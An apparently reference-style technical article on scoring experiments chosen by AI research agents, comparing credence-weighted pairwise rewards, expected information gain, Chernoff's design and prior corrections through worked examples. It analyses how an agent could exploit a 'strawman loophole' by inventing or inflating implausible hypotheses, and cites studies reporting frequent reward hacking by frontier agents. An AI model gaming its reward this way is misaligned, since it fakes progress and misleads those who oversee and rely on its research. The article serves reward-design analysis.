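# Credence-weighted experiment rewards and the neglect of unlikely but true hypotheses

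## Rewarding an AI agent for experiments that separate hypotheses

A credence-weighted reward is a rule for scoring the experiments an AI research agent chooses to run. An experiment scores well when rival hypotheses predict different results for it, and each hypothesis counts in proportion to its credence, the probability that the agent (or a model, or a research community) currently assigns to it. The weighting keeps an agent from earning reward by refuting absurd rivals, but it also means that testing an unlikely hypothesis earns very little reward, even when the hypothesis is true.

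Statisticians worked out the formulas behind such rewards in the 1950s and 1960s for human experimenters. Agents built on language models can now propose hypotheses, pick an experiment, read the result and revise their hypotheses by themselves. Many pick experiments on a similar principle. *ATLAS* (2026), a system that tries to work out how an unknown learner makes its choices, designs each experiment to maximise the disagreement among its candidate models. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) describes measuring where the leading models disagree most as a standard strategy.

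### Credence, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a chemical reaction sped up by an enzyme runs fast for a few minutes and then slows, sooner than the supply of starting material would explain. The reaction's product may be sticking to the enzyme and blocking it, or the enzyme may be decaying in the tube. A biochemist who knows the enzyme might give blocking a credence of 0.7 and decay a credence of 0.3. The enzyme numbers here and below are illustrative. The two credences sum to 1 because the biochemist assumes there are no other explanations, which is a strong assumption.

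Credences held before an experiment are the prior, and credences held after it are the posterior. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, a survey of the field, describe them as states of knowledge before and after seeing the data. The likelihood connects the two. It is the probability that a hypothesis gives to a particular result. Suppose the biochemist adds some product at the very start. If product blocks the enzyme, the reaction should start slowly, and allowing for measurement error the likelihood of a slow start might be 0.9. If the enzyme merely decays with time, a slow start would be a fluke, with a likelihood of 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. After a slow start:

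- blocking: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- decay: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03
- posterior credence in blocking: 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) = 0.95

A start at full speed would, by the same calculation, lower the credence in blocking to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) = 0.21. Either result changes the credences a lot. An experiment would not change them at all if both hypotheses gave every possible result the same likelihood, as they do for timing the original slowdown again with a better stopwatch.

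### Why a designer would pay for separation

A designer can compute how well an experiment separates hypotheses before anyone runs it, because the calculation uses only the hypotheses and their predictions. Rewarding the agent for discovering the truth is the more obvious choice, but it requires a judge who already knows the answer.

This reward also addresses what Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, regard as the bottleneck in automated science. Language models propose more experiments than a laboratory can run, and the hard part is deciding which are informative. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that the Robot Scientist, a laboratory system from 2004, selected experiments about as well as people did and much more efficiently than choosing at random or choosing the cheapest. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination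 Criteria*, simulated an experimenter trying to find the one coin in a set that landed heads 45% of the time, when the others landed heads 50% of the time. With three coins, choosing each toss by its expected information took 1,518 tosses on average, against 2,695 for tossing coins at random. With twelve coins, the averages were 6,060 and 24,206.

Rewarding only good outcomes, such as a material with better properties, has a different weakness. *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (2026) uses the search for superconductors to illustrate a "reward trap", in which an agent keeps exploiting its current paradigm. Its remedy is to value information as well as yield.

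Separating hypotheses is still only a proxy for usefulness. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that a measurement can distinguish two models without changing any decision, if both imply the same intervention. The strawman loophole is a worse problem, because an agent can use it to collect reward without learning anything.

### The strawman loophole

The simplest reward for separation counts the pairs of hypotheses that an experiment tells apart. An agent can exploit this count if it also writes the list of hypotheses, as many agents do. For example, in Albert, a system that the British research agency ARIA (2026) described in June, a "Theorist" component produces several hypotheses and matching experiments, and a "Director" component chooses which hypothesis to test next.

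In the enzyme example, when blocking and decay are the only hypotheses on the list, adding product at the start separates one pair and earns 1 point. Now the agent adds ten strawmen, rivals put forward only because they are easy to refute. For example, the reaction slows because of the colour of the label on the tube, the ink on it, or the glue behind it. All ten predict that the reaction in an unlabelled tube will not slow. The agent peels off the label, and the reaction slows as before. This separates each of the ten strawmen from each of the two serious explanations and earns 20 points. Adding product would earn only 11, since it separates blocking from decay and from the ten strawmen, all of which predict a start at full speed. The agent therefore gets a larger reward for peeling off the label, and it can increase that reward by inventing more strawmen.

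Rewarding each separated pair with the product of its two credences, instead of 1 point, closes the loophole. If each of the ten strawmen about the label has a credence of one in a million, peeling off the label earns about 0.00001, their total credence. Adding product earns about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, some 21,000 times more. A longer list of strawmen does not help the agent either, because the pairs that involve them can add at most their total credence to the reward. Credence weighting therefore has high strawman resistance, meaning that an agent can gain little by adding strawmen and refuting them.

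Indirect evidence suggests that an agent would use such a loophole. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents to be reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that defeat its purpose. Prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. Anthropic reports similar behaviour in its automated research agents, which received scores from a remote service. Capping submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was very tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

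Those results bear on an assumption in the arithmetic above, that the agent cannot freely choose the credences that determine its reward. An agent that could assign each of its label stories a credence of 0.1 could exploit the loophole again. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiCompass, a discovery scaffold in which the language model itself assigns credences to the current hypotheses. This is harmless as long as nothing rewards the model for distorting them. A designer who used those credences to compute a training reward would need some outside check on them.

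### The pairwise reward and its ancestor

Written out in full, the pairwise credence-weighted reward for an experiment e is

R(e) = Σ p_i p_j D_ij(e), summed over all pairs of hypotheses i and j.

Here p_i is the credence in hypothesis i, and D_ij(e) measures how well experiment e separates i from j. D is 0 when the two hypotheses give every result the same probability and 1 when no result is possible under both. A simple choice for D is half the sum, over all results, of the absolute difference between the probabilities the two hypotheses give that result. For the enzyme test with measurement error, D = ½ × (|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8, and the reward is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.168.

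This formula derives from one in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967), which addresses research where theory suggests several mechanisms for one phenomenon, each with its own mathematical model. After every experiment, Box and Hill's procedure recalculates which conditions would discriminate best among the models in the next one. Its criterion is also a sum over pairs of models, with each pair weighted by the product of the two models' credences. *Objective Bayesian Model Discrimination in Follow-up Experimental Designs* (Consonni and Deldossi, 2014) still uses this form to choose follow-up runs for industrial experiments.

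Meeter and colleagues justify the product p_i p_j as follows. If an experimenter knew that hypothesis i was true, it would make sense to look for evidence against each rival j in proportion to p_j, since the likelier rivals are the ones that still need ruling out. But i is true only with probability p_i, so the experimenter also multiplies by p_i and sums over every i.

Box and Hill used the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions instead of a D that stops at 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the experiment would produce in favour of the true hypothesis, and it has no upper limit. Meeter and colleagues pointed out in 1968 that a very large divergence can outweigh a very small product of credences and lead the experimenter to test hypotheses that earlier data have nearly ruled out. For bell-shaped predictions of equal spread, the two-way divergence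 is the squared distance between the predicted values, measured in standard deviations. Two serious rivals with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, one standard deviation apart, then contribute 0.21. A strawman with a credence of one in a million contributes about 1 if its prediction lies a thousand standard deviations from theirs. An absurd hypothesis can easily make a prediction that extreme, so credence weighting resists strawmen only when D has an upper limit.

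Their report also notes that with only two hypotheses, the product p_1 p_2 is the same for every experiment, so it cannot affect which experiment ranks highest. Credence weighting can steer an agent away from an unlikely hypothesis only when there are at least three hypotheses and the agent could spend its time on another pair instead.

### Expected information gain

The other standard formula goes back to Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, who built on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. The formula starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a set of credences is:

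H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when one hypothesis holds all the credence, and it is highest when all hypotheses hold equal shares. Expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the experiment:

EIG(e) = H(now) − Σ P(y) H(after result y), summed over the possible results y.

*Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification* (Hainy, Price and colleagues, 2019) describes expected information gain, also called mutual information, as the most popular criterion for telling models apart. Box and Hill wanted to use it too, but the exact value required a difficult integral, so they adopted a pairwise sum that is an upper bound on it. Information gain needs no artificial ceiling, because finding out whether a one-in-a-million strawman is true yields at most about 0.00002 bits on average.

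The credences enter through P(y), the probability of each result. Because no one knows which hypothesis is true, P(y) is an average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by credence. A result that only an unlikely hypothesis predicts therefore has a small P(y) and counts for little when the formula averages over results. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) accepts that this is the right calculation for a Bayesian, but notes that there are cases in which the Box–Hill criterion favours one design although another is uniformly better at leading to the right conclusion.

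Both formulas also assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. Cang tested what happens when it is not. Two AI agents had to discover an equation whose curve contained a narrow peak, and their starting data missed the peak. The smooth curves that fitted those data all agreed across the gap, so disagreement among them gave no reason to look there. GPT-6.1-Sol, the agent that followed disagreement more closely, took a measurement inside the peak in 1 of 32 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 19. Random sampling would have done so in 82% of trials. Better weights cannot solve the problem of a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, which is separate from the problem of a listed hypothesis with a low credence.

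### Three hypotheses and two tests

The following example and its arithmetic are original to this reference. They show how the weighting affects a hypothesis that is on the list. Hypothesis A is the incumbent, which holds much of the credence. B is an established rival. N is a novel hypothesis, seriously proposed but with low credence because it is new or conflicts with accepted theory. Two noise-free tests are available, so each hypothesis predicts one definite result for each test.

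| Hypothesis | Credence | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, incumbent | 0.60 | negative | negative |
| B, established rival | 0.39 | positive | negative |
| N, novel | 0.01 | negative | positive |

Test 1 separates B from A and N. Test 2 separates N from A and B. D is 1 for every separated pair and 0 for the remaining pair, so the pairwise rewards are:

- Test 1: (0.60 × 0.39) + (0.39 × 0.01) = 0.2340 + 0.0039 = 0.2379
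- Test 2: (0.60 × 0.01) + (0.39 × 0.01) = 0.0060 + 0.0039 = 0.0099

Test 1 earns 24 times as much. The information gains are measured from a starting entropy of 1.0384 bits, of which A contributes 0.4422, B 0.5298 and N 0.0664.

- Test 1 comes out positive with probability 0.39, which leaves B certain and the entropy at 0. It comes out negative with probability 0.61. A then holds 0.60 / 0.61 = 0.984 and N holds 0.016, with an entropy of 0.1207 bits. The average is 0.61 × 0.1207 = 0.0736, so the gain is 1.0384 − 0.0736 = 0.965 bits.
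- Test 2 comes out positive with probability 0.01, which leaves N certain and the entropy at 0. It comes out negative with probability 0.99. A then holds 0.606 and B holds 0.394, with an entropy of 0.9673 bits. The average is 0.99 × 0.9673 = 0.9576, so the gain is 1.0384 − 0.9576 = 0.081 bits.

The ratio is now 12 to 1. Test 2 does relatively better under information gain because less likely results carry more information, and a positive result would carry log₂(100) = 6.6 bits. But information gain multiplies those bits by the 1% chance of a positive result, so test 2 still scores far lower.

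The agent's neglect of N is consistent with its own credences. If those credences are well calibrated, hypotheses like N are false 99 times in 100, and a laboratory that dropped everything to test each of them would get mostly negative results. But the formulas use only the credence of each hypothesis, so they treat N exactly as they would treat a strawman with a credence of 0.01. The weighting that limits the reward for testing strawmen therefore also limits the reward for testing serious new hypotheses.

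If N is true, Test 1 comes out negative and eliminates B. Credence in N rises only from 0.01 to 0.016, while credence in A rises from 0.60 to 0.984. Entropy falls by 0.918 bits, so an agent rewarded for reducing uncertainty would earn nearly the full amount for becoming almost sure of the wrong answer. Only Test 2 would reveal that N is true, raising its credence from 0.01 to 1, but it has the lowest expected reward when the agent chooses a test. Whether the agent runs it later depends on the resources each test needs, noise and how long the work goes on.

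## When theory predicts that a true but unlikely hypothesis goes untested

Suppose that N is true and that the agent has just run Test 1, which eliminated B and left the incumbent A with a credence of 0.984 and N with 0.016. Running Test 1 again would earn nothing, because A and N both predict another negative result. Test 2 can still distinguish them, and it earns 0.984 × 0.016 = 0.016 under the pairwise reward, or 0.121 bits if the reward is expected information gain. Both rewards are small, but if tests are free the agent still has reason to run Test 2. It gets a positive result and learns that N is true, so credence weighting has delayed the discovery by one test.

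Noise lengthens the delay less than one might expect. Suppose each test gives the wrong result 10% of the time. As long as B and N each hold less than half the credence, both reward formulas favour Test 1 when B is more credible than N, and Test 2 when N is more credible. Each negative result on Test 1 divides the odds of B against N by nine. Those odds start at 39 to 1, so two negatives in a row make N more credible than B. If N had started with a credence of one in a million, six negatives would have been enough, and seven positives on Test 2 would then have raised its credence above one half. The delay grows with the logarithm of the odds against N, so making a hypothesis 10,000 times less likely only about triples the delay.

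Low credence therefore leaves a true hypothesis untested only if some further condition holds. Plausible conditions are that tests cost money, that budgets run out, and that work on the incumbent hypothesis keeps producing new questions.

### What turns delay into exclusion

Suppose each test has a cost, and the agent stops when no test's reward exceeds its cost. Suppose also that the cost is a tenth of Test 1's initial reward. Under the pairwise reward, the cost is 0.024 and Test 2's reward is 0.016, so the agent stops. Under information gain, the cost is 0.097 bits and Test 2's reward is 0.121 bits, so the agent runs Test 2 and discovers N. Information gain again allows for a higher cost, but it still leaves N undiscovered once a test costs more than about 12.5% of Test 1's initial reward, compared with about 7% under the pairwise reward.

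An agent that has stopped testing gets no new results, so it remains 98.4% sure of a false hypothesis. This is entrenchment, in which the favored hypothesis keeps its credence because nobody runs the test that could lower it. Whether this happens depends partly on how certain the agent must be before it stops. If its designer requires 99% certainty, the agent has to run Test 2, but if 98% is enough, it does not.

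Whether N gets tested also depends on how the cost enters the formula. Kujala (2015), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, analyses an experimenter who divides the expected information gain by the expected cost instead of subtracting the cost from the gain. A high cost makes this ratio small but never negative, so under this formula the experimenter never has a reason to stop. If Test 2 were expensive, N would be tested later, but it would still be tested if the money lasted.

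The budget often runs out before the agent reaches Test 2. With a budget of one test, the agent runs only Test 1. The same happens with larger budgets when the incumbent has more rivals. If we divide B's credence of 0.39 equally among ten established rivals, each with its own test, Test 2 becomes the eleventh test. An agent with a budget of ten tests then never tests N, although each of its choices was sensible.

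The agent chooses each test as if it were the last, an approach that Chernoff (1973) calls "myopic" in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*. He writes that it seems to give satisfactory results in many cases, but hedges because people seldom compare it with the optimal procedure. Huan and colleagues survey newer methods that plan several experiments ahead, but planning ahead does little to get N tested if the plan maximises the same reward. At a credence of 0.01, there are only 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether N is true, so no series of tests, however long, can be expected to yield more information than that on the question.

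New questions can keep N untested even when tests are free and time is unlimited. Suppose that after Test 1 the agent notices that A comes in two versions, which it considers 60% and 40% likely if A is true. A test that separates them earns about 0.24 under the pairwise reward, roughly 15 times as much as Test 2. If every answer raises another question of this kind, Test 2 never becomes the best test available, and the agent keeps earning high rewards for refining a false theory.

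Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, constructs two cases with the same structure. In one, an experimenter wants to locate two thresholds, one to the left of zero and one to the right. At each threshold the chance of a positive response changes from 50% to some other value, and the change is larger on the left. A probe on the left is therefore more informative, no matter how precisely the experimenter knows the left threshold. An experimenter who maximises information probes the left side forever and never locates the threshold on the right. In the other case, the experimenter makes noisy observations of an endless row of coin flips. Once the experimenter has learned a little about one coin, observing the next becomes more informative, so no coin is observed enough to determine how it landed.

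Neither case involves an unlikely hypothesis like N, which is neglected because of its low credence. The right-hand threshold is neglected because its responses are noisier. As with N, though, both cases involve a competing line of work that never becomes less rewarding. Paninski suspected that these cases had little practical relevance for neurophysiology and the psychology of perception, where the unknown quantities lie within a limited range and responses change smoothly. It is less clear that a research programme built around an accepted theory has similar limits.

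### Sellers who stop learning

Economists had already shown that a rational decision maker can fail to learn the truth even with unlimited time. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) models a shop's prices as the arms of a bandit, a slot machine with several levers whose payout rates the player does not know. The seller has a finite set of prices, observes how customers respond to the price it charges, and maximises profit over an endless future in which later profits count for less. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy is not, in general, certain to learn the true demand eventually.

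A simplified version shows why. The usual price brings in 1 unit of profit a week. The seller has a credence p that a new price would bring in 2 units a week, and otherwise expects it to bring in nothing. One week at the new price would settle the matter. If each week's profit counts for δ times as much as the profit of the week before, the experiment is worthwhile only when

2p + (1 − p)δ > 1, which means p > (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

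With δ = 0.9, the seller experiments only if p is above 9%. With δ = 0.99, the threshold falls to just under 1%, so a hypothesis as unlikely as N barely qualifies. A seller below the threshold keeps the usual price forever. Sales at that price match the seller's expectations every week and provide no information about the new price, so p never changes. The seller has made no error, because the experiment was not worth its expected cost.

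Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied the general problem, in which a decision maker can give up some reward now for information that may increase rewards later. Under general conditions, the decision maker's beliefs converge, but they may not converge to the truth. The optimal strategy leads to complete learning in some cases and incomplete learning in others. Aghion and co-authors (1991) also extended Rothschild's finding to sellers with a much wider choice of actions than a short list of prices.

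These results do not apply directly to an AI agent rewarded only for information. The seller in the example gives up a week's profit to try the new price, but the agent gives up nothing by running Test 2 once Test 1 can provide no more information. The agent makes a similar sacrifice when tests have a cost, or when running Test 2 means passing up a test with a higher reward. The theorems on incomplete learning therefore support the argument about costs and endless new questions, but they give no reason to expect credence weighting by itself to cause problems.

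Chernoff's survey describes a game with two arms whose success rates the player knows, without knowing which rate belongs to which arm. The player may try to identify the better arm after a fixed number of pulls, or to collect as many successes as possible along the way. For the second goal, the best strategy is always to pull the arm that currently looks better, so Chernoff considered the game a failure as a model of the conflict between collecting successes and learning which arm is better. The conflict is absent probably because every pull of either arm gives evidence on which arm is which. A decision maker gets stuck neglecting a possibility only if some action brings a high reward and reveals nothing about that possibility. Test 1 is such an action, because A and N predict the same result for it.

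### Why maximising information usually finds the truth

With free tests and a fixed set of questions, there is a theorem in the agent's favour. Paninski proved that an experimenter who always picks the most informative experiment is consistent, which means that the experimenter's credence eventually concentrates around the true model. Applied to a finite list of hypotheses, his main conditions are mild:

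- The true hypothesis must start with more than zero credence.
- For every false hypothesis, some available experiment must be able to tell it from the true one.

For models with continuous parameters, Paninski also requires that the range of possibilities be limited and that the predictions change smoothly across it. The endless row of coins violates the first condition, and the two thresholds violate the second.

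Kujala pointed out that Paninski's proofs were incomplete and supplied new ones under weaker assumptions. For a finite list, his argument starts from the fact that the information from all future tests together cannot, on average, exceed the agent's initial uncertainty, which was 1.04 bits in the example. The gains from the tests it runs must therefore shrink towards zero. But as long as A and N both keep some credence, the gain from Test 2 stays above a certain positive amount. Eventually every other test offers less than that, and the agent runs Test 2. Kujala also showed that the agent need not pick the best experiment, as long as each choice, from some point on, captures at least a fixed fraction of the largest gain available.

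This result is strong in that it holds however low N's credence was at the start, but it applies only in the long run and puts no limit on how long that takes. It therefore guarantees nothing for a laboratory with money for ten tests, or for an agent that stops when the reward falls below the cost.

### Chernoff's design: test the leader against its hardest rival

Chernoff proposed a way of choosing experiments in which credences play no part. He begins *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1992), a reprint of his 1959 paper, with a scientist who knows little at first, runs tentative experiments and gradually forms a more definite view of the underlying theory. His procedure uses the view formed so far to choose the next experiment. It works as follows:

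1. Find the hypothesis that gives the results so far the highest likelihood, ignoring its prior credence.
2. Work out how strongly each experiment would be expected to separate this leader from each rival if the leader were true. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Box and Hill also used.
3. Choose the mixture of experiments that does best against whichever rival is hardest to separate from the leader, and draw the next experiment at random from that mixture.
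4. Stop when the leader's likelihood exceeds that of every rival by a set factor.

In symbols, if i is the leader and q(e) is the share of runs that goes to experiment e, the experimenter chooses q to maximise

min over rivals j of Σ q(e) D(i, j; e), summed over all experiments e,

where D is now the divergence.

Suppose A leads and both tests have the 10% error rate. With natural logarithms, each run of Test 1 gives an expected 1.76 units of evidence against B and none against N, and Test 2 does the reverse. The best mixture is half and half, because if either test got more than half the runs, the rival that the other test addresses would become the hardest to rule out. Test 2 therefore gets half the runs while A leads, whether N's credence is 1% or one in a million. If N takes the lead, Test 2 gets every run, because it separates N from both A and B.

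Chernoff ignores credences and in return gets a guarantee for every hypothesis. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) gives the modern form of the result. As the permitted error probability shrinks, the expected number of runs when hypothesis i is true approaches the logarithm of one over that probability, divided by the best value of the formula above. In this limit, no other procedure with the same reliability needs fewer runs on average, whichever hypothesis is true. For an error probability of one in a thousand, the approximation gives about four runs if N is true and about eight if A is true, though it is rough for such small numbers. When A is true, about four of the eight runs go to ruling out N.

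The original proof assumes that every experiment separates every pair of hypotheses at least slightly. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (2013) calls this the positivity assumption and credits Chernoff with the procedure for two hypotheses and Bessler (1960) with the extension to many. The A, B and N example violates the assumption because Test 1 cannot separate A from N. An experimenter might then settle on a false hypothesis and keep running experiments that cannot expose it. The 2012 paper removes the assumption by having the experimenter occasionally pick an experiment uniformly at random, whichever hypothesis leads. Paninski suggested a similar remedy for his two failures, with random experiments that become rarer over time, but left the general proof to others. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for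 Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended Chernoff's results beyond finite lists of hypotheses.

The procedure has a weakness when an agent writes its own list of hypotheses, because a strawman counts as much as N. If the agent adds the ten strawmen about the label on the tube, and peeling off the label refutes all ten, that test gets a third of the runs while A leads. If each strawman needs its own test, the ten tests take ten twelfths of the runs, leaving one twelfth for Test 2. Chernoff's guarantee protects every hypothesis on the list, so its usefulness depends on how well the agent chooses them.

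### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior

Thompson sampling, another common rule, sometimes acts on low-credence hypotheses by chance. At each step the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current credences and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. An action that is best only under N therefore comes up in about 1% of steps. If the other actions reveal nothing about N, the agent waits 100 steps on average before trying that action, and has a 60% chance of not trying it in the first 50.

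Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, asked how much such an agent loses if its credences are wrong to begin with. They compared Thompson sampling under the correct prior with Thompson sampling under a mistaken one and proved that the difference in expected total reward is at most

2 × H² × TV × B.

H is the number of steps, and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. TV is the total-variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the agent gives N a credence of 1% and the correct figure is 2%, with the difference taken from A, then TV is 0.01. Over ten steps with B = 1, the agent loses at most 2 units of reward out of a possible 10.

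The guarantee weakens quickly with more steps. At 50 steps the bound reaches 50 units, the most the agent could lose, so from then on it excludes nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that, for the worst priors, no bound can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor. In the very long run, though, even a tiny credence in the truth, a "grain of truth", is enough for the agent to end up with the best policy. That is of little help to a laboratory with a fixed budget, and Simchowitz and colleagues themselves call the grain-of-truth argument uninformative for short tasks.

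The bound is an average over problems drawn from the correct prior, so problems in which N is true count only as often as they occur. An agent could fail in every one of them and still lose little on average. The proof also covers only algorithms whose choices change gradually as their credences change. This excludes an agent that always runs the top-scoring test, because when B and N are almost equally credible, a tiny shift in credence can move that agent entirely from Test 1 to Test 2.

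### When neglect is the right policy

The best argument for leaving credence weighting alone is that the low reward for testing N is correct. Suppose the agent's credences are calibrated, every truth is worth the same and every test takes the same resources. A laboratory that runs a hundred tests on hypotheses like N can then expect one discovery. If it runs them on hypotheses like B, with a credence of 39%, it can expect 39.

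By the same argument, the example is misleading because it assumes that N is true, which nobody in the laboratory knows. A rule that gets N tested must also reward tests of the false hypotheses that look just like it, because the designer has to set the reward before anyone knows which hypothesis will succeed.

This defence seems correct if its assumptions hold. Neglecting N is then a fault only if the credences are wrong, some truths are worth more than others, or many agents make the same mistake.

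Suppose that 5% of the hypotheses to which an agent assigns 1% credence are true. Testing them is then worth five times what the agent thinks. Miscalibration is unusually hard to discover at low credences, because an agent that never tests its 1% hypotheses never gets the results that would reveal the error. An audit could reveal it. If a laboratory tested 100 of these hypotheses and the credences were calibrated, it would expect one success and would see four or more only about 2% of the time. If the true rate were 5%, it would see four or more about 74% of the time. A hundred tests is a large audit, but the result would apply to every later hypothesis in the same class. This is a reason to run some low-reward tests even if none of them is worth running for its own result.

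The prediction assumes that confirming N and confirming B are worth the same. If confirming N is worth V times as much, testing N has the higher expected value when 0.01 × V exceeds 0.39, or V > 39. A new theory that opened up a whole field might well be worth that much. This supports a reward that accounts for value, but such a reward wouldn't encourage anyone to test an unlikely hypothesis that would change little if it were true.

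Stakes can also differ because later work depends on the answer. Suppose that after Test 1 the agent plans a long series of experiments on the details of A, all of which would be worthless if N were true. One run of Test 2 would reveal this in advance. N's credence is now 0.0164, so the run would save an expected 0.0164 of each planned experiment, which adds up to more than one experiment once the series is longer than 61. A calibrated agent that planned for the value of its results would therefore run Test 2 early, whereas one that picks whichever test earns the most separation would go straight on to the details of A. This makes the endless supply of new questions the most worrying of the three conditions, because it both keeps the agent from choosing Test 2 and increases the number of experiments wasted if the agent is wrong about A.

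If laboratories make independent errors, one may still test N after another wrongly dismisses it. Suppose there are 50 laboratories, each with a 95% chance of rating N too low to test. If they judge independently, the chance that none of them tests N is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If they all rely on the same judgement, the chance is 95%. Agents built on one language model may be closer to the second case. Fifty identical agents would be inefficient even if they were perfectly calibrated, because they would all begin with Test 1. If the tests are noise-free, 49 of those runs are redundant, and the group would lose nothing by moving one agent to Test 2.

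## What floors, tempered priors and uniform mixtures cost in strawman resistance

A designer who wants the agent to test N can change the weights in the reward without changing the agent's credences. These selection weights determine which experiment scores best, so N can count for 5% in the choice of tests while the agent still reports a 1% credence in it. Any such change moves weight from well-supported hypotheses to unlikely ones, so it can also give strawmen more weight.

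The calculations below for A, B, N and the strawmen are original to this reference. They use the pairwise reward and noise-free tests unless stated otherwise. For a noise-free test with two possible results, the sum over pairs simplifies to

R = W(1 − W),

where W is the total weight of the hypotheses that predict one of the two results. Under credence weighting, W is 0.01 for Test 2, which gives the familiar reward of 0.0099.

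### Three formulas

A credence floor replaces every credence below some minimum with that minimum. With a minimum of 0.05,

w_i = max(p_i, 0.05), divided by the sum of these values over all hypotheses.

The floor raises N's weight to 0.05 and the sum of the weights to 1.04. After normalization, N's weight is 0.05 / 1.04 = 0.048, and the reward for Test 2 is 0.046.

A uniform mixture sets aside a fixed fraction of the weight and divides it equally among all K hypotheses. With a fraction of 0.2,

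w_i = 0.8 p_i + 0.2/K.

With three hypotheses, N's weight is 0.008 + 0.067 = 0.075, and Test 2 earns 0.069.

A tempered prior raises each credence to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescales:

w_i = p_i^β, divided by the sum of these values over all hypotheses.

Setting β = 1 gives credence weighting, and setting β = 0 weights all hypotheses equally. The examples here use β = 1/2, which means taking square roots. The square roots of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 are 0.775, 0.624 and 0.1, so N's weight is 0.1 / 1.499 = 0.067, and Test 2's reward is 0.062.

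### What the extra weight achieves

With a floor, a tempered prior or a uniform mixture, the agent still starts with Test 1, because it earns between 0.234 and 0.243. In the earlier example, where each test cost 0.024, the agent stopped after a negative result on Test 1 because Test 2 then earned only 0.016. After the same result, Test 2 now earns 0.046 with the floor, 0.100 with the mixture and 0.101 with the tempered prior, so the agent runs it in all three cases and discovers N.

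The corrections help less when the agent can run only a few tests. Suppose again that ten established rivals have a credence of 0.039 each and that the agent can run ten tests. The mixture and the tempered prior preserve the order of the credences, so N is still eleventh. The floor raises N and the ten rivals to 0.05, so whether the agent tests N depends on how it breaks ties.

An endless supply of new questions also remains a problem. After Test 1, the reward for a test that separates two versions of A is three to five times the reward for Test 2, instead of about fifteen times, so an agent that always picks the highest reward still picks that test.

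Drawing hypotheses at random, as in Thompson sampling, would solve both problems. If the agent draws in proportion to selection weight and runs the test that bears on the hypothesis drawn, it picks N on average once in 21 draws with the floor, once in 15 with the tempered prior and once in 13 with the mixture, instead of once in 100.

### Twenty strawmen

Now the agent adds 20 strawmen about the label on the tube, each with a credence of one in a million. They predict the same results as A on Tests 1 and 2. As before, peeling off the label refutes all of them at once but does not help separate A, B and N.

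The table gives the rewards calculated for this report. The last row repeats the tempered-prior calculation for strawmen with a credence of one in ten thousand.

| Selection weights | Test 2, no strawmen | Test 2, 20 strawmen | Peeling off the label | Test 1, 20 strawmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credences | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.00002 | 0.238 |
| Floor of 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0.250 | 0.155 |
| Uniform mixture, 0.2 | 0.069 | 0.016 | 0.144 | 0.218 |
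| Tempered prior, β = 1/2 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.242 |
| Tempered prior, likelier strawmen | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.232 |

The floor does worst, because it makes peeling off the label the most rewarding experiment and cuts the reward for testing N by almost half. Under the mixture, the reward for peeling off the label is lower than for Test 1 but nine times as high as for Test 2. Test 2 still has a higher reward than peeling off the label only under the tempered prior, and only while the credences in the strawmen are very low.

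The rules differ in how much more weight they give N than a strawman. N is 10,000 times as credible as a one-in-a-million strawman. Credence weighting preserves that ratio, and the square root reduces it to 100. With 23 hypotheses, the mixture gives N less than twice the weight of a strawman, and the floor gives both the same weight.

Under the floor, two strawmen are therefore enough to make peeling off the label more rewarding than Test 2, and eight make it more rewarding than Test 1. The strawmen's total share of the weight grows with their number, from 49% for 20 strawmen to 83% for 100. Once there are 80, N has less weight than it would with no correction.

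The mixture limits the damage because the strawmen's total weight can never be much more than the 0.2 set aside. Peeling off the label therefore earns at most about 0.16, however many strawmen the agent adds. But each added strawman weakens N's protection, because the same 0.2 is divided among more hypotheses. A hypothesis gains from the mixture only if its credence is below 1/K, so N gains nothing once the list has 100 entries.

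Under the tempered prior, n strawmen with credence q outweigh N when n is greater than (p_N/q)^β. That takes more than 100 strawmen at a credence of one in a million, but only 11 at one in ten thousand, so the rule is sensitive to small inflations of credence. An agent that reports one in ten thousand instead of one in a million raises its label reward from 0.013 to 0.104, and few auditors could tell which credence is right for a story about glue.

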